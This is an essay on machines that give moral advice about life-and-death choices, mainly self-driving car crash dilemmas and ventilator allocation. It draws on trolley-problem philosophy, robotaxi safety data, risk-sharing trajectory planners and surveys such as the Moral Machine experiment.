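# Moral advisor systems for self-driving car dilemmas and other life-and-death choices

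## What a moral advisor system is, and when it can advise

A moral advisor system is a machine that advises a person or an institution on what is right but leaves the decision to them. The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) described one in detail in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, before chatbots made the idea practical. Most of their examples are everyday choices, such as which bin to put an empty cup in or which restaurant suits a diner who cares about animals. It is harder to say what such a machine could contribute when someone may die.

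A self-driving car with one passenger comes round a bend at 50 kilometres an hour. Three people are crossing the road ahead, and the car cannot stop in time. If it holds its course, it will probably kill them. If it swerves, it will hit a concrete barrier and probably kill the passenger. LaCroix (2022) discusses a case like this in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. It is usually called a crash dilemma, a traffic situation in which every available manoeuvre will probably harm someone.

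Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. One is 71, arrived an hour ago and has perhaps a 40% chance of surviving on the ventilator. The other is 38, has just arrived and has perhaps a 70% chance. Whoever doesn't get it will almost certainly die.

### Advisors, decision support, and machines that act

In Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, the user supplies moral criteria, and the software gathers the relevant facts and returns the option that best fits the criteria, or a ranked list. Its advice is conditional: if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do. Other designs don't recommend an option. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want advisors that question users and prompt them to work out the answer themselves. Both kinds fit the definition because a human still decides.

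Decision-support systems include moral advisor systems, but also any other system that gives a human decision-maker predictions, rankings or recommendations, whether or not it presents them as moral. A program that estimates each patient's chance of survival is decision support, and it becomes a moral advisor system when it offers guidance on who ought to get the ventilator.

A machine that acts by itself is not an advisor, however much moral reasoning its designers put into it, because no one has a decision left to make when it acts. A fixed rule in software, such as "Brake fully if a collision is less than a second away", is not advice either, because an engineer has already made the decision and the machine carries it out.

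These lines are harder to draw in practice, because whether software counts as a moral advisor system depends more on how it is used than on what product it is. Suppose the doctor describes the two patients to a chatbot built on a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. If the chatbot replies that the younger patient should have the ventilator because she is more likely to survive, it is serving as a moral advisor system, even if its makers sold it for writing emails. If the doctor asks only for survival rates and gets only those, the same chatbot is serving as decision support.

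A score that ranks patients is harder to classify, because it looks like decision support but depends on a moral choice about what to count. Ranking by chance of survival favours the 38-year-old, while ranking by order of arrival favours the other patient. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) makes that choice explicit by proposing a method for building human moral judgment into AI, with the allocation of kidneys for transplant as the test case. A ranking made this way is a moral advisor system if the doctor is free to depart from it. If the hospital obliges the doctor to treat whoever ranks highest, the doctor is no longer deciding and the score has become part of a rule.

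A car's emergency braking software acts without asking anyone, so it is clearly not an advisor. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard, does not count it as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment and the driver is still driving. But someone could have advised the engineer who chose how early and how hard the car brakes, since braking too readily can endanger whoever is following.

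### The trolley cases

Much of the argument about crash dilemmas draws on trolley cases, thought experiments in which someone must choose between letting several people die and causing the death of fewer. (Whether these cases resemble real traffic is disputed.) The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose which of two tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone in the tram's way will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he produces a culprit for a crime. He can do so only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

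Both men can save five people by causing the death of one. Most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one person, yet most are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

Utilitarians judge an act by the total good and harm it produces. If they count only deaths, they prefer one death to five in both the driver's case and the judge's. They can point to further harms in the judge's case, especially the corruption of justice, but Foot anticipated this. She replaced the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal, and noted that we are still horrified. Deontologists judge an act by duties and rights that can forbid it even when it would do the most good. They can therefore treat the driver and the judge differently, but it is hard to say what the difference is.

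One answer, which Foot took from Catholic moral thought, is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not intend, even where aiming at that harm would be wrong. The driver would have no reason to kill the man on the track if he escaped, whereas the judge needs his victim dead. Foot had once found such arguments conclusive, but she came to prefer a different explanation. We have negative duties to refrain from injuring people and positive duties to help them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver faces two negative duties and cannot keep both, so he should do the least injury he can, while the judge would have to injure one man to help five.

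Foot also had a hospital case that resembles the ventilator case. A patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug, and then five others arrive who could each be saved by a fifth of it. Foot argued that we may give the drug to the five, because we are only choosing whom to aid, but that we may not kill a man to make a serum from his body. The ventilator case is also a choice of whom to aid, but with one life on each side, a utilitarian can't decide by counting lives and would have to compare the patients' odds of survival or the years each stands to gain. Once the older patient is on the machine, taking it away looks more like injuring him than declining to give it to him did, so Foot's distinction gives no quick answer.

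Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a gap in Foot's explanation. In her case, the trolley's driver has fainted and a bystander stands at a switch. The bystander can throw the switch and kill one person, or do nothing and let five die. Foot's account implies that he should not throw it, but Thomson thought he plainly may. A surgeon, however, may not cut up a healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients, even though he also has to choose between killing one and letting five die. The difference between killing and letting die therefore cannot explain both verdicts.

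Thomson considered whether the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses his victim, but she gave this explanation up because of her loop case. The surgeon needs the young man's body, whereas the bystander would still save the five if the side track were empty. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of a heavy workman on it stops the trolley from reaching them, so the bystander needs him there. Thomson could not believe that the extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

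Thomson proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and does so by means that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning the trolley wrongs nobody if it somehow misses the one person. A man on a footbridge who pushes a heavy stranger into the trolley's path would also shift the threat from five to one, but the push infringes the stranger's rights even if he lands unhurt. In a phrase Thomson took from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, rights "trump" utilities, so a greater total good is not enough to justify infringing a right. She conceded that it was not clear to her why redirecting a threat should be an exception.

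Thomson later withdrew her verdict about the bystander. She considered a case in which he has a third option, to turn the trolley onto himself, which morality does not require him to do. As an Oxford University Press chapter guide summarises her argument, if he will not sacrifice his own life, he may not sacrifice another man's, and if that is so with three options, it should be so with two. The argument bears on the car dilemma, where the third option is to hit the barrier and sacrifice the passenger. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a paper on her change of mind, argues that her later view is mistaken.

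Whichever theory is right, the pattern in people's judgments is robust. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 website visitors about the cases. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice at the switch, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. They point out that the footbridge differs from the switch in two ways, because the death is the means of saving the five and the agent has to use physical force on the victim. The loop has the first feature but not the second, at least as many people read it. Acceptance is 9 points lower in the loop than at the switch and another 21 points lower on the footbridge, which suggests that physical force matters a good deal. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the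 order is better evidence than the percentages.

Philosophers split the same way in a 2020 survey. PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* page reports 63% for switching and 13% against, and its *Footbridge* page reports 22% for pushing and 56% against.

The switch case is a poor test of how a machine reasons because utilitarians and many deontologists agree about it, while they disagree about the footbridge case. An advisor's designer still can't determine from any of this which verdict is correct.

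Foot's distinction also bears on what an advisor should be allowed to discuss. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest programming theirs to give no advice about killing people, because they think justified killings are very rare and users could decide those cases unaided, as they do now. They allow that more sophisticated software might one day recognize the exceptions. Their rule would seem to exclude the cases of the judge, the surgeon and perhaps the swerving car. It need not exclude the ventilator case, if withholding a machine from one patient to give it to another is a failure to aid and not a killing. A designer who writes such a filter has to take a side in the argument between Foot and Thomson, but may not realize it.

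### Who is driving

The SAE standard sorts driving automation into six levels, which NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes by who drives and who watches the road. At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the human does both. A Level 1 system helps continuously with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system helps with both, but the driver stays fully responsible. At Level 3, the system drives, and the human must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area. Level 5 extends that to all roads and conditions, and NHTSA lists it as unavailable to consumers. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report published by Autohaus in November 2026, says Mercedes and BMW are giving up Level 3 for now while robotaxis spread. By contrast, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that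 Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027.

### When advice can arrive

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres every second. If the three pedestrians come into view 14 metres ahead, nobody has time to read a sentence of advice, let alone weigh it and turn the wheel. Even a Level 3 driver who is ready to take over is hardly better able to use advice than a passenger asleep in a robotaxi. LaCroix notes that the problem arises before full automation, because human reactions are too slow for split-second moral decisions.

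Faster computing does not help either, because even if a machine could produce advice within a millisecond, a person would still need time to take it in. If the machine acts without waiting for the person, it is no longer an advisor.

For self-driving cars, advice has to reach the people who write, approve or choose the car's rules before a dilemma arises. Doctors can often get advice while they are still deciding, as can military commanders planning an attack.

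| Who receives the advice | When | About what |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Months or years before any crash | How the software weighs one collision against another |
| Regulator | Before approving a car or changing the rules | Which priorities to require, permit or forbid |
| Owner | Before a journey, if the car offers a choice | How far to favour passengers over other people |
| Driver or passenger | Never during the crash itself | Nothing |
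| Doctor | Minutes to days before acting | Which patient to treat, or whether to continue treatment |
| Commander | Minutes to weeks before an attack | Whether the likely harm to civilians rules it out |

The timing of the advice changes the question as well as the audience. The doctor asks about two people, can examine both, and can later give the system facts it lacked. The engineer asks about a rule that will apply on every journey by every car of that model, to passengers and pedestrians she cannot identify, in situations she has only partly foreseen. Unlike a driver in an emergency, she has time to consult others and test the rule, so she cannot blame panic if it turns out to be a bad one. A hospital can put itself in the same position by deciding in advance how to share out ventilators in a shortage. How badly the engineer needs moral advice depends on how often cars meet crash dilemmas.

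## Whether self-driving cars face trolley dilemmas

The argument that engineers do need moral advice about crash dilemmas has three premises:

1. Some collisions are unavoidable, however well a car drives.
2. In some of these collisions, the choice of manoeuvre settles who gets hurt.
3. People with time to reflect shape that choice in advance.

If all three claims are true, someone at the car company is already answering a version of the trolley problem, perhaps without noticing. Critics have disputed each claim.

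### Whether careful driving prevents the dilemma

Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became the robotaxi company Waymo, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that his team had never encountered a case where the car had to pick between two victims. He said such a case would usually mean the car had made a mistake a few seconds earlier, and that the right response would almost always be to brake hard.

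A simple calculation supports him. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, ten metres ahead of a car doing 50 kilometres an hour, the car can't stop in time. Even if the software reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes about as hard as a dry road allows, the car needs roughly 15 metres to stop and hits the child at about 32 kilometres an hour. At 30 kilometres an hour, the same car stops in about 6 metres. A car that slows down whenever a van blocks its view can therefore stop for anyone who steps out, and doesn't have to choose whom to hit.

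The safety record of driverless taxis also supports him. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It says they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and 82% fewer that caused any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with about 65.

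The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with an expected 58, so the gap is clearly large but its exact size is uncertain. The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, not freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

None of this shows that dilemmas don't occur. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and sorts them by type, such as pedestrian or front-to-rear, so its counts don't show whether the car had two bad options. Even if none of the 271.3 million miles contained a crash dilemma, the true rate could be as high as one in 90 million miles, by a standard statistical rule for events not yet observed. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so at that rate a country of such cars might see over 30,000 dilemmas annually, though the real number could be far smaller.

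Some collisions are beyond a robotaxi's control. According to a crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026 when an SUV came up behind it at high speed, crossed two lanes and struck its rear corner. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. In Phoenix that November, an oncoming car travelling at speed hit a stationary Waymo and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. These crashes are not dilemmas, because neither robotaxi seems to have had any useful manoeuvre to choose.

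Waymo's worst recent trouble did not involve a dilemma either. Its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo had to halt freeway rides in the state for the second time that year. It then stopped them in all five areas where it offered them, from San Francisco to Miami, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

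These failures support the engineers' view that ordinary driving competence matters more at present than a theory of whom to hit. They also weaken the claim that careful driving will keep cars out of dilemmas, because the cars do not yet drive carefully enough everywhere. A car that enters a closed lane by mistake could have road workers ahead of it and fast traffic beside it.

LaCroix gives a simpler reply to the argument that these situations are rare. The car will still do something when it meets one, so its software needs some response. That is true, but it doesn't show how much effort the response deserves. If an engineer can spend a month on either recognizing construction zones or ranking victims, the incidents so far suggest that construction zones are the better use of the time.

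### Certainty and risk

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016) accept that self-driving cars will crash, but deny that these crashes are much like trolley cases. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, they imagine a car carrying five passengers, with a heavy truck heading straight for it. The car can save the five by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. The case superficially resembles Thomson's bystander at the switch.

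In Thomson's case, however, both outcomes are certain, while the car can only estimate what will happen. The truck driver may brake or steer back into his lane, and the truck may be lighter than it looks. The pedestrian may jump clear or survive the impact. Nyholm and Smids argue that reasoning about such risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes, so a verdict on the switch doesn't carry over to the truck. They add that trolley cases set aside who is legally and morally responsible for the danger, which nobody can do after a real crash. Trolley cases also have one person deciding on the spot, while many people plan a car's responses ahead of time.

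Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, raises an engineer's doubts about what the car can perceive. Current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and they cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Children are harder to detect than adults because they are smaller. In the case of the bend and the concrete barrier, the software might register only two of the three pedestrians, plus a shape that is probably a person but could be a pushchair or a bag.

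In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich finds a tension in the set-up, since the car must have lost so much control that a crash is inevitable, yet kept enough to steer into one victim and not the other. Tyres have limited grip, so hard steering leaves less for braking.

The two conditions can hold together, but mostly at high speed. At 100 kilometres an hour on a dry road, a car needs about 48 metres to stop after its brakes engage, but in principle it can move two metres sideways within about 20 metres. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time but can still swerve. At 50 kilometres an hour the two distances are about 12 and 10 metres, which leaves only a narrow range in which the car can swerve but not stop. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers the slower roads, where this kind of choice is therefore rarest.

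Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default and swerve only if they can reliably estimate the added risk of swerving. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping already permits evasion only where it is at least as safe as braking. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't remove the moral question. Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that braking is not always the safest response, since a car may skid on a wet road or be too close to the one behind. Of the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's figures, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, by far the largest group. These include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault, so they don't show that Waymo brakes too hard, only that a rule about braking has to take account of the vehicle behind.

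Lin also defends the artificiality of trolley cases. He argues that scientists simplify conditions in a laboratory to isolate one variable, and that philosophers do the same when they stipulate that the five will certainly die. The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair make the same argument in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). They construct a traffic version of the footbridge case, in which an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is about to hit five pedestrians and the only way to stop it is to steer a small car with one passenger into its path. They judge sacrificing the passenger impermissible, although they think a car may swerve away from a larger group towards a smaller one.

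Hölzer objects that the authors are inconsistent, because they set probabilities aside when they defend the thought experiments but insist to lawmakers that probabilities matter. A law has to cover a likely broken leg as well as a certain death, and the simplified cases don't help lawmakers weigh one against the other.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Geoff Keeling (2020) rejects four arguments against using trolley cases: that they will never happen, that real crashes differ from them morally, that learned software can't deliberate in the way they require, and that they pose the wrong question. Defenders also have a good reply to the objection that trolley cases involve certain outcomes while real driving involves risk. Certainty is the limit of risk as the probability approaches 100%, so a principle that gives an appalling answer when the deaths are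 certain will hardly give a good one when they are 99% likely. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an EU expert group that takes a similar view, treating dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management.

Trolley cases can show that a moral principle is wrong, but they can't give us a complete one. Foot's strict duty not to injure people, for example, can't also forbid putting anyone at the slightest risk of injury, or nobody could drive to work. The duty needs a threshold, a level of risk that we may impose on others without wronging them, and we can't find that threshold by thinking about trams and switches. Nyholm and Smids are right that where it lies is a further question, but the simpler cases may still be relevant to it.

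### What people decide in advance

The people who make a self-driving car's software seem to shape its choices beforehand, but Himmelreich disputes the trolley-case picture of how they do it. Trolley cases suit a design in which an engineer writes explicit rules, such as "Swerve if this saves more people". Much driving software instead learns its behaviour from examples, and no line of code specifies whom to protect. In 2022, LaCroix described systems that learn the whole task this way, from camera images to steering. He also noted that it is difficult to train them for emergencies, because crashes are rare, so the system sees few examples, and because a moral dilemma may have no agreed right answer to train it on.

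Learned software makes human influence less direct but doesn't remove it, because people still choose the training examples, decide what to reward and penalize, and set the tests that a car must pass before release. They also influence the outcome by what they leave out. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. As LaCroix recounts, the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "person" and "other object", and its makers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. That omission left those pedestrians less protected than others, though perhaps nobody involved thought of it as a moral decision.

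Developers could use crash dilemmas to test how a learned system behaves before release. LaCroix warns against scoring the system by how often it agrees with a survey such as the Moral Machine, an online collection of people's answers to such dilemmas. A high score would show that the car matches average opinion, but not that it acts rightly. He argues that thought experiments are meant to test principles, and that philosophers never meant the trolley problem to come with a list of correct answers.

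Himmelreich also complains that crash dilemmas draw attention away from everyday driving. For example, how much should a car slow down at a crossing where a hedge hides the pavement, and how large a gap should it wait for before turning across oncoming traffic? Each answer trades one person's safety against another's, or safety against the car's progress. Because every car of a model runs the same software, a small bias recurs millions of times. The IEAI, a Munich institute for AI ethics, says that even mundane decisions about braking and distance determine which road users bear more risk.

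This supports the argument's last premise, although it looks like an objection. People make moral choices about traffic in advance, for every journey, whether or not the car ever meets a crash dilemma. It also means that the engineer needs advice less about how to rank victims in a rare emergency than about how the car should spread small risks across everyone it passes.

### Sharing out risk

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, recommended this change of subject in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). Risk in this sense is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. An engineer who manages risk asks how likely each manoeuvre is to hurt each person, how badly, and which combination of risks is acceptable, rather than whom the car should kill. For example, if a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right moves 30 centimetres to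 the right, it shifts a little risk from its passengers to the cyclist, even though no one is about to die.

Geisslinger argued in an earlier paper for a similar move from the trolley problem to an "ethics of risk", and the planner he built with Poszler and Lienkamp implements this idea in working code. A planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path. Theirs generates many possible paths from the car's current position and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user nearby. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, for example by whether anyone's risk exceeds a fixed maximum, and gives each path in the best available level a penalty score. The car follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, and then the process starts again.

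The planner uses a neural network to predict where each road user will go. The network gives a spread of positions around the most likely one, and the probability of a collision depends on how far the car's planned position overlaps with that spread. Harm is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a collision would seriously injure the person. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from American crash records, fitting one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

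The main input to these curves is how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity, which depends on the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, she undergoes about 94% of the change and the car about 6%. The angle and point of impact also matter. The designers deliberately excluded personal characteristics such as age and gender. The risk to a person on a given path is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along it.

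The planner applies five ethical principles. One is the maximum acceptable risk, which works as a filter. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind her would not, the car stays behind, however late its passenger is. The other four make up the risk cost:

risk cost = (w₁ × average risk) + (w₂ × average difference in risk) + (w₃ × greatest possible harm) − (w₁ × responsibility discount)

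Each w is a weight that fixes how much a principle counts.

- **Average risk** is the utilitarian element. It adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of people, so it favours the path with the least risk overall.
- **Average difference in risk** compares the road users in pairs. It penalizes paths that are safe for most people but dangerous for one.
- **Greatest possible harm** looks only at how badly the worst-hit person could suffer, and ignores how likely that is. The designers took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. Because it ignores probability, they allow for raising it to a power, which makes a number between 0 and 1 smaller.
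- **The responsibility discount** gives less weight in the average to people who create the danger themselves, such as a driver who breaks a traffic rule. It never reduces anyone's weight to nothing.

While a valid path exists, the planner also counts comfort and progress towards the destination. When none does, only the risk cost matters.

The team ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with all the weights equal. For comparison, they also ran a "selfish" planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The ethical planner left the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, and put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at markedly lower risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car's occupants because a collision hurts them more.

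The result is less impressive for the crashes that happened in the simulation, where total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in their risk model. Both explanations are plausible, but the second is a problem for the planner, which can only distribute risk fairly if its estimates are right. The team also had to leave the responsibility discount out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car. They concede that responsibility is hard to judge anyway. A car would struggle to tell a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing danger.

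### Whose view of the risk

A self-driving car's sensors may show that it has plenty of room to cut in front of a slower vehicle from that vehicle's blind spot. The other driver doesn't know this, and may be startled into braking or swerving. The calculated risk can therefore depend on whose information is used. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that tries to take this into account. Geisslinger's planner uses the car's uncertainty about other road users, but not their uncertainty about the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues say it misses every such asymmetry, which is too strong, because its harm estimates do distinguish a cyclist from a car.

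Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three settings. An egoistic car minimizes the risk from its own perspective, an altruistic car minimizes the risk from everyone else's, and a collective car minimizes the two combined. They used 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions and the rest were merging lanes and recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran the altruistic and collective settings three times in each scenario, varying how well other road users could predict the car's movements.

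Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own accumulated risk over a journey by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. But when others could predict its movements well, the collective car merged into a narrow gap that it otherwise declined.

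The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at considerably more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. Designing a car to always sacrifice itself for outsiders may therefore give them very little extra protection.

This evidence is limited because the other vehicles in the simulations didn't react to the car, and the researchers assigned the levels of predictability by hand, since models that could estimate them are still at an early stage. The percentages also start from different baselines, so subtracting the 8% from the 22% doesn't give a net gain. Still, the direction of the result is useful to engineers because it suggests that a small increase in the passengers' risk can bring a larger proportional reduction in other people's risk.

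### What the restatement leaves undecided

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized Geisslinger's planner soon after it appeared. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

A car that has to pass a cyclist on a narrow road can take one of two paths. Path A runs close to the cyclist. Path B leaves her more room but takes the car nearer to a parked lorry, which endangers the passenger.

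| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Total risk | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Difference between the two | 0.015 | 0.011 |

A rule that minimizes total risk picks A. A rule that protects whoever is worst off picks B, because the person in most danger on B faces slightly less risk than the person in most danger on A. A rule that prefers equal risks also picks B. The collective setting of Tolksdorf and colleagues adds up everyone's risk with equal weight, so it would choose A if these figures already reflect each person's perspective.

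If these numbers are the chances of a serious injury, then over 10,000 such encounters path A would seriously injure about 160 cyclists and 10 passengers, while path B would seriously injure about 40 cyclists and 150 passengers. Path B would therefore injure about 120 fewer cyclists and 140 more passengers. The engineer who sets the rule is choosing between these two groups, even though the numbers look too small to matter for one journey and no single car ever faces a crash dilemma.

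In the table, "worst off" means the person with the highest risk, but in Geisslinger's formula it means the person who could suffer the greatest harm, however unlikely that harm is. If the cyclist would be the worst hurt in a collision on either path, and equally badly on both, that term of the formula has the same value for both paths.

Suppose that it drops out for this reason and that nobody is at fault. The planner then has to balance average risk against equality. Average risk is 0.001 lower on path A (0.0085 against 0.0095), but the difference in risk is 0.004 smaller on path B. The car therefore takes path A only if average risk has more than four times the weight of equality. With equal weights, as in the team's simulations, it takes path B. If the cyclist has broken a traffic rule and the planner counts only half her risk in the average, the threshold drops from four to one, and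 equal weights produce a tie. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.0155 would rule out path A before any weighing.

A moral advisor system could do this arithmetic for the engineer across thousands of scenarios. It could show her how each set of weights would affect cyclists and passengers, and warn her if her weights led to results she had already rejected. But she would still need a reason to set the ratio above or below four, and the risk figures don't supply one. Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They planned to ask road users for their preferences, and thought a social consensus should settle the values.

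## Using public opinion to decide what a car should do

One way to look for a social consensus is to survey many people about what a car should do in a crash dilemma. Engineers and lawmakers could take the results as advice, and a program trained on the answers could advise them about dilemmas the survey didn't include.

Part of the case for using public opinion is that there is no better option, since philosophers still disagree about the principles. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes combining ordinary people's opinions. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) makes the practical argument that even a rule all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens disliked it enough to stay out of the cars.

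### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
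| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | The median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protects its passengers, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a relative to save more people |
| 4 | 267 | With 100 points to divide among algorithms, participants gave the one that sacrifices its passenger a median of 50 for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for their own |
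| 5 | 376 | The median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70 out of 100, but average support for requiring it by law stayed below 50 |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it |

Bonnefon and his colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone is safer on foot if other people's cars minimize deaths, but each buyer is tempted by a car that puts its own passengers first. A law could require all self-driving cars to minimize deaths, but participants disliked the idea. If the law also put them off buying self-driving cars, the delay in adoption might cause more deaths than the law prevented.

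The same people can give one answer about what is right, another about what they would buy and a third about what the law should demand, so anyone using public opinion as advice has to decide which answer to use. The purchase answers are easy to discount as self-interest, but the answers about the law are harder to discount because someone can consistently admire a sacrifice and think that nobody should be forced to make it. Thomson relied on a similar idea when she held that morality does not require the bystander to turn the trolley onto himself.

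Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had measured public opinion when the issue was very new and that it might change. They also asked about buying a car, and people may be less choosy about a ten-minute robotaxi ride than about a car they buy to take their children to school.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website went online in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had used it to make 39.6 million decisions. Each dilemma shows a self-driving car that can stay on course or swerve. Either way it kills one group and spares another, and the user clicks on the outcome they think is better. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

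Users see 13 dilemmas in a session. One is completely random. The other twelve cover gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans against pets) and the number of lives, with two dilemmas on each. The software also randomizes which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors give about 26 million possible dilemmas.

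The randomization lets researchers isolate the effect of each factor. To measure the effect of age, Awad and colleagues took the probability that users spared the young characters and subtracted the probability that they spared the old ones, averaging over all the other attributes. A young group might cross legally in one dilemma and illegally in the next, but over millions of dilemmas such differences cancel out. The result, which statisticians call an average marginal component effect, was 0.49 for age, or 49 percentage points. Since one group lives whenever the other dies, users must have spared the young in about three-quarters of these dilemmas.

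An average like this could mean that three-quarters of people always spare the young, or that everyone does so three-quarters of the time, depending on the circumstances. Someone writing rules for the car would want to know which is true.

Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who obeyed the law. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. They barely distinguished pedestrians from passengers. Among individual characters, they were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they ranked the criminal below the dog.

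Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine effects were, and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young is much weaker there.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Users there favoured the young, women and the fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

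Some of the variation between countries correlates with social conditions. Users in more unequal countries gave more weight to whether characters were rich or poor, and users in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers. The first correlation complicates the use of local opinion as guidance, because it suggests that a car tuned to the opinions of an unequal society would add to the inequality.

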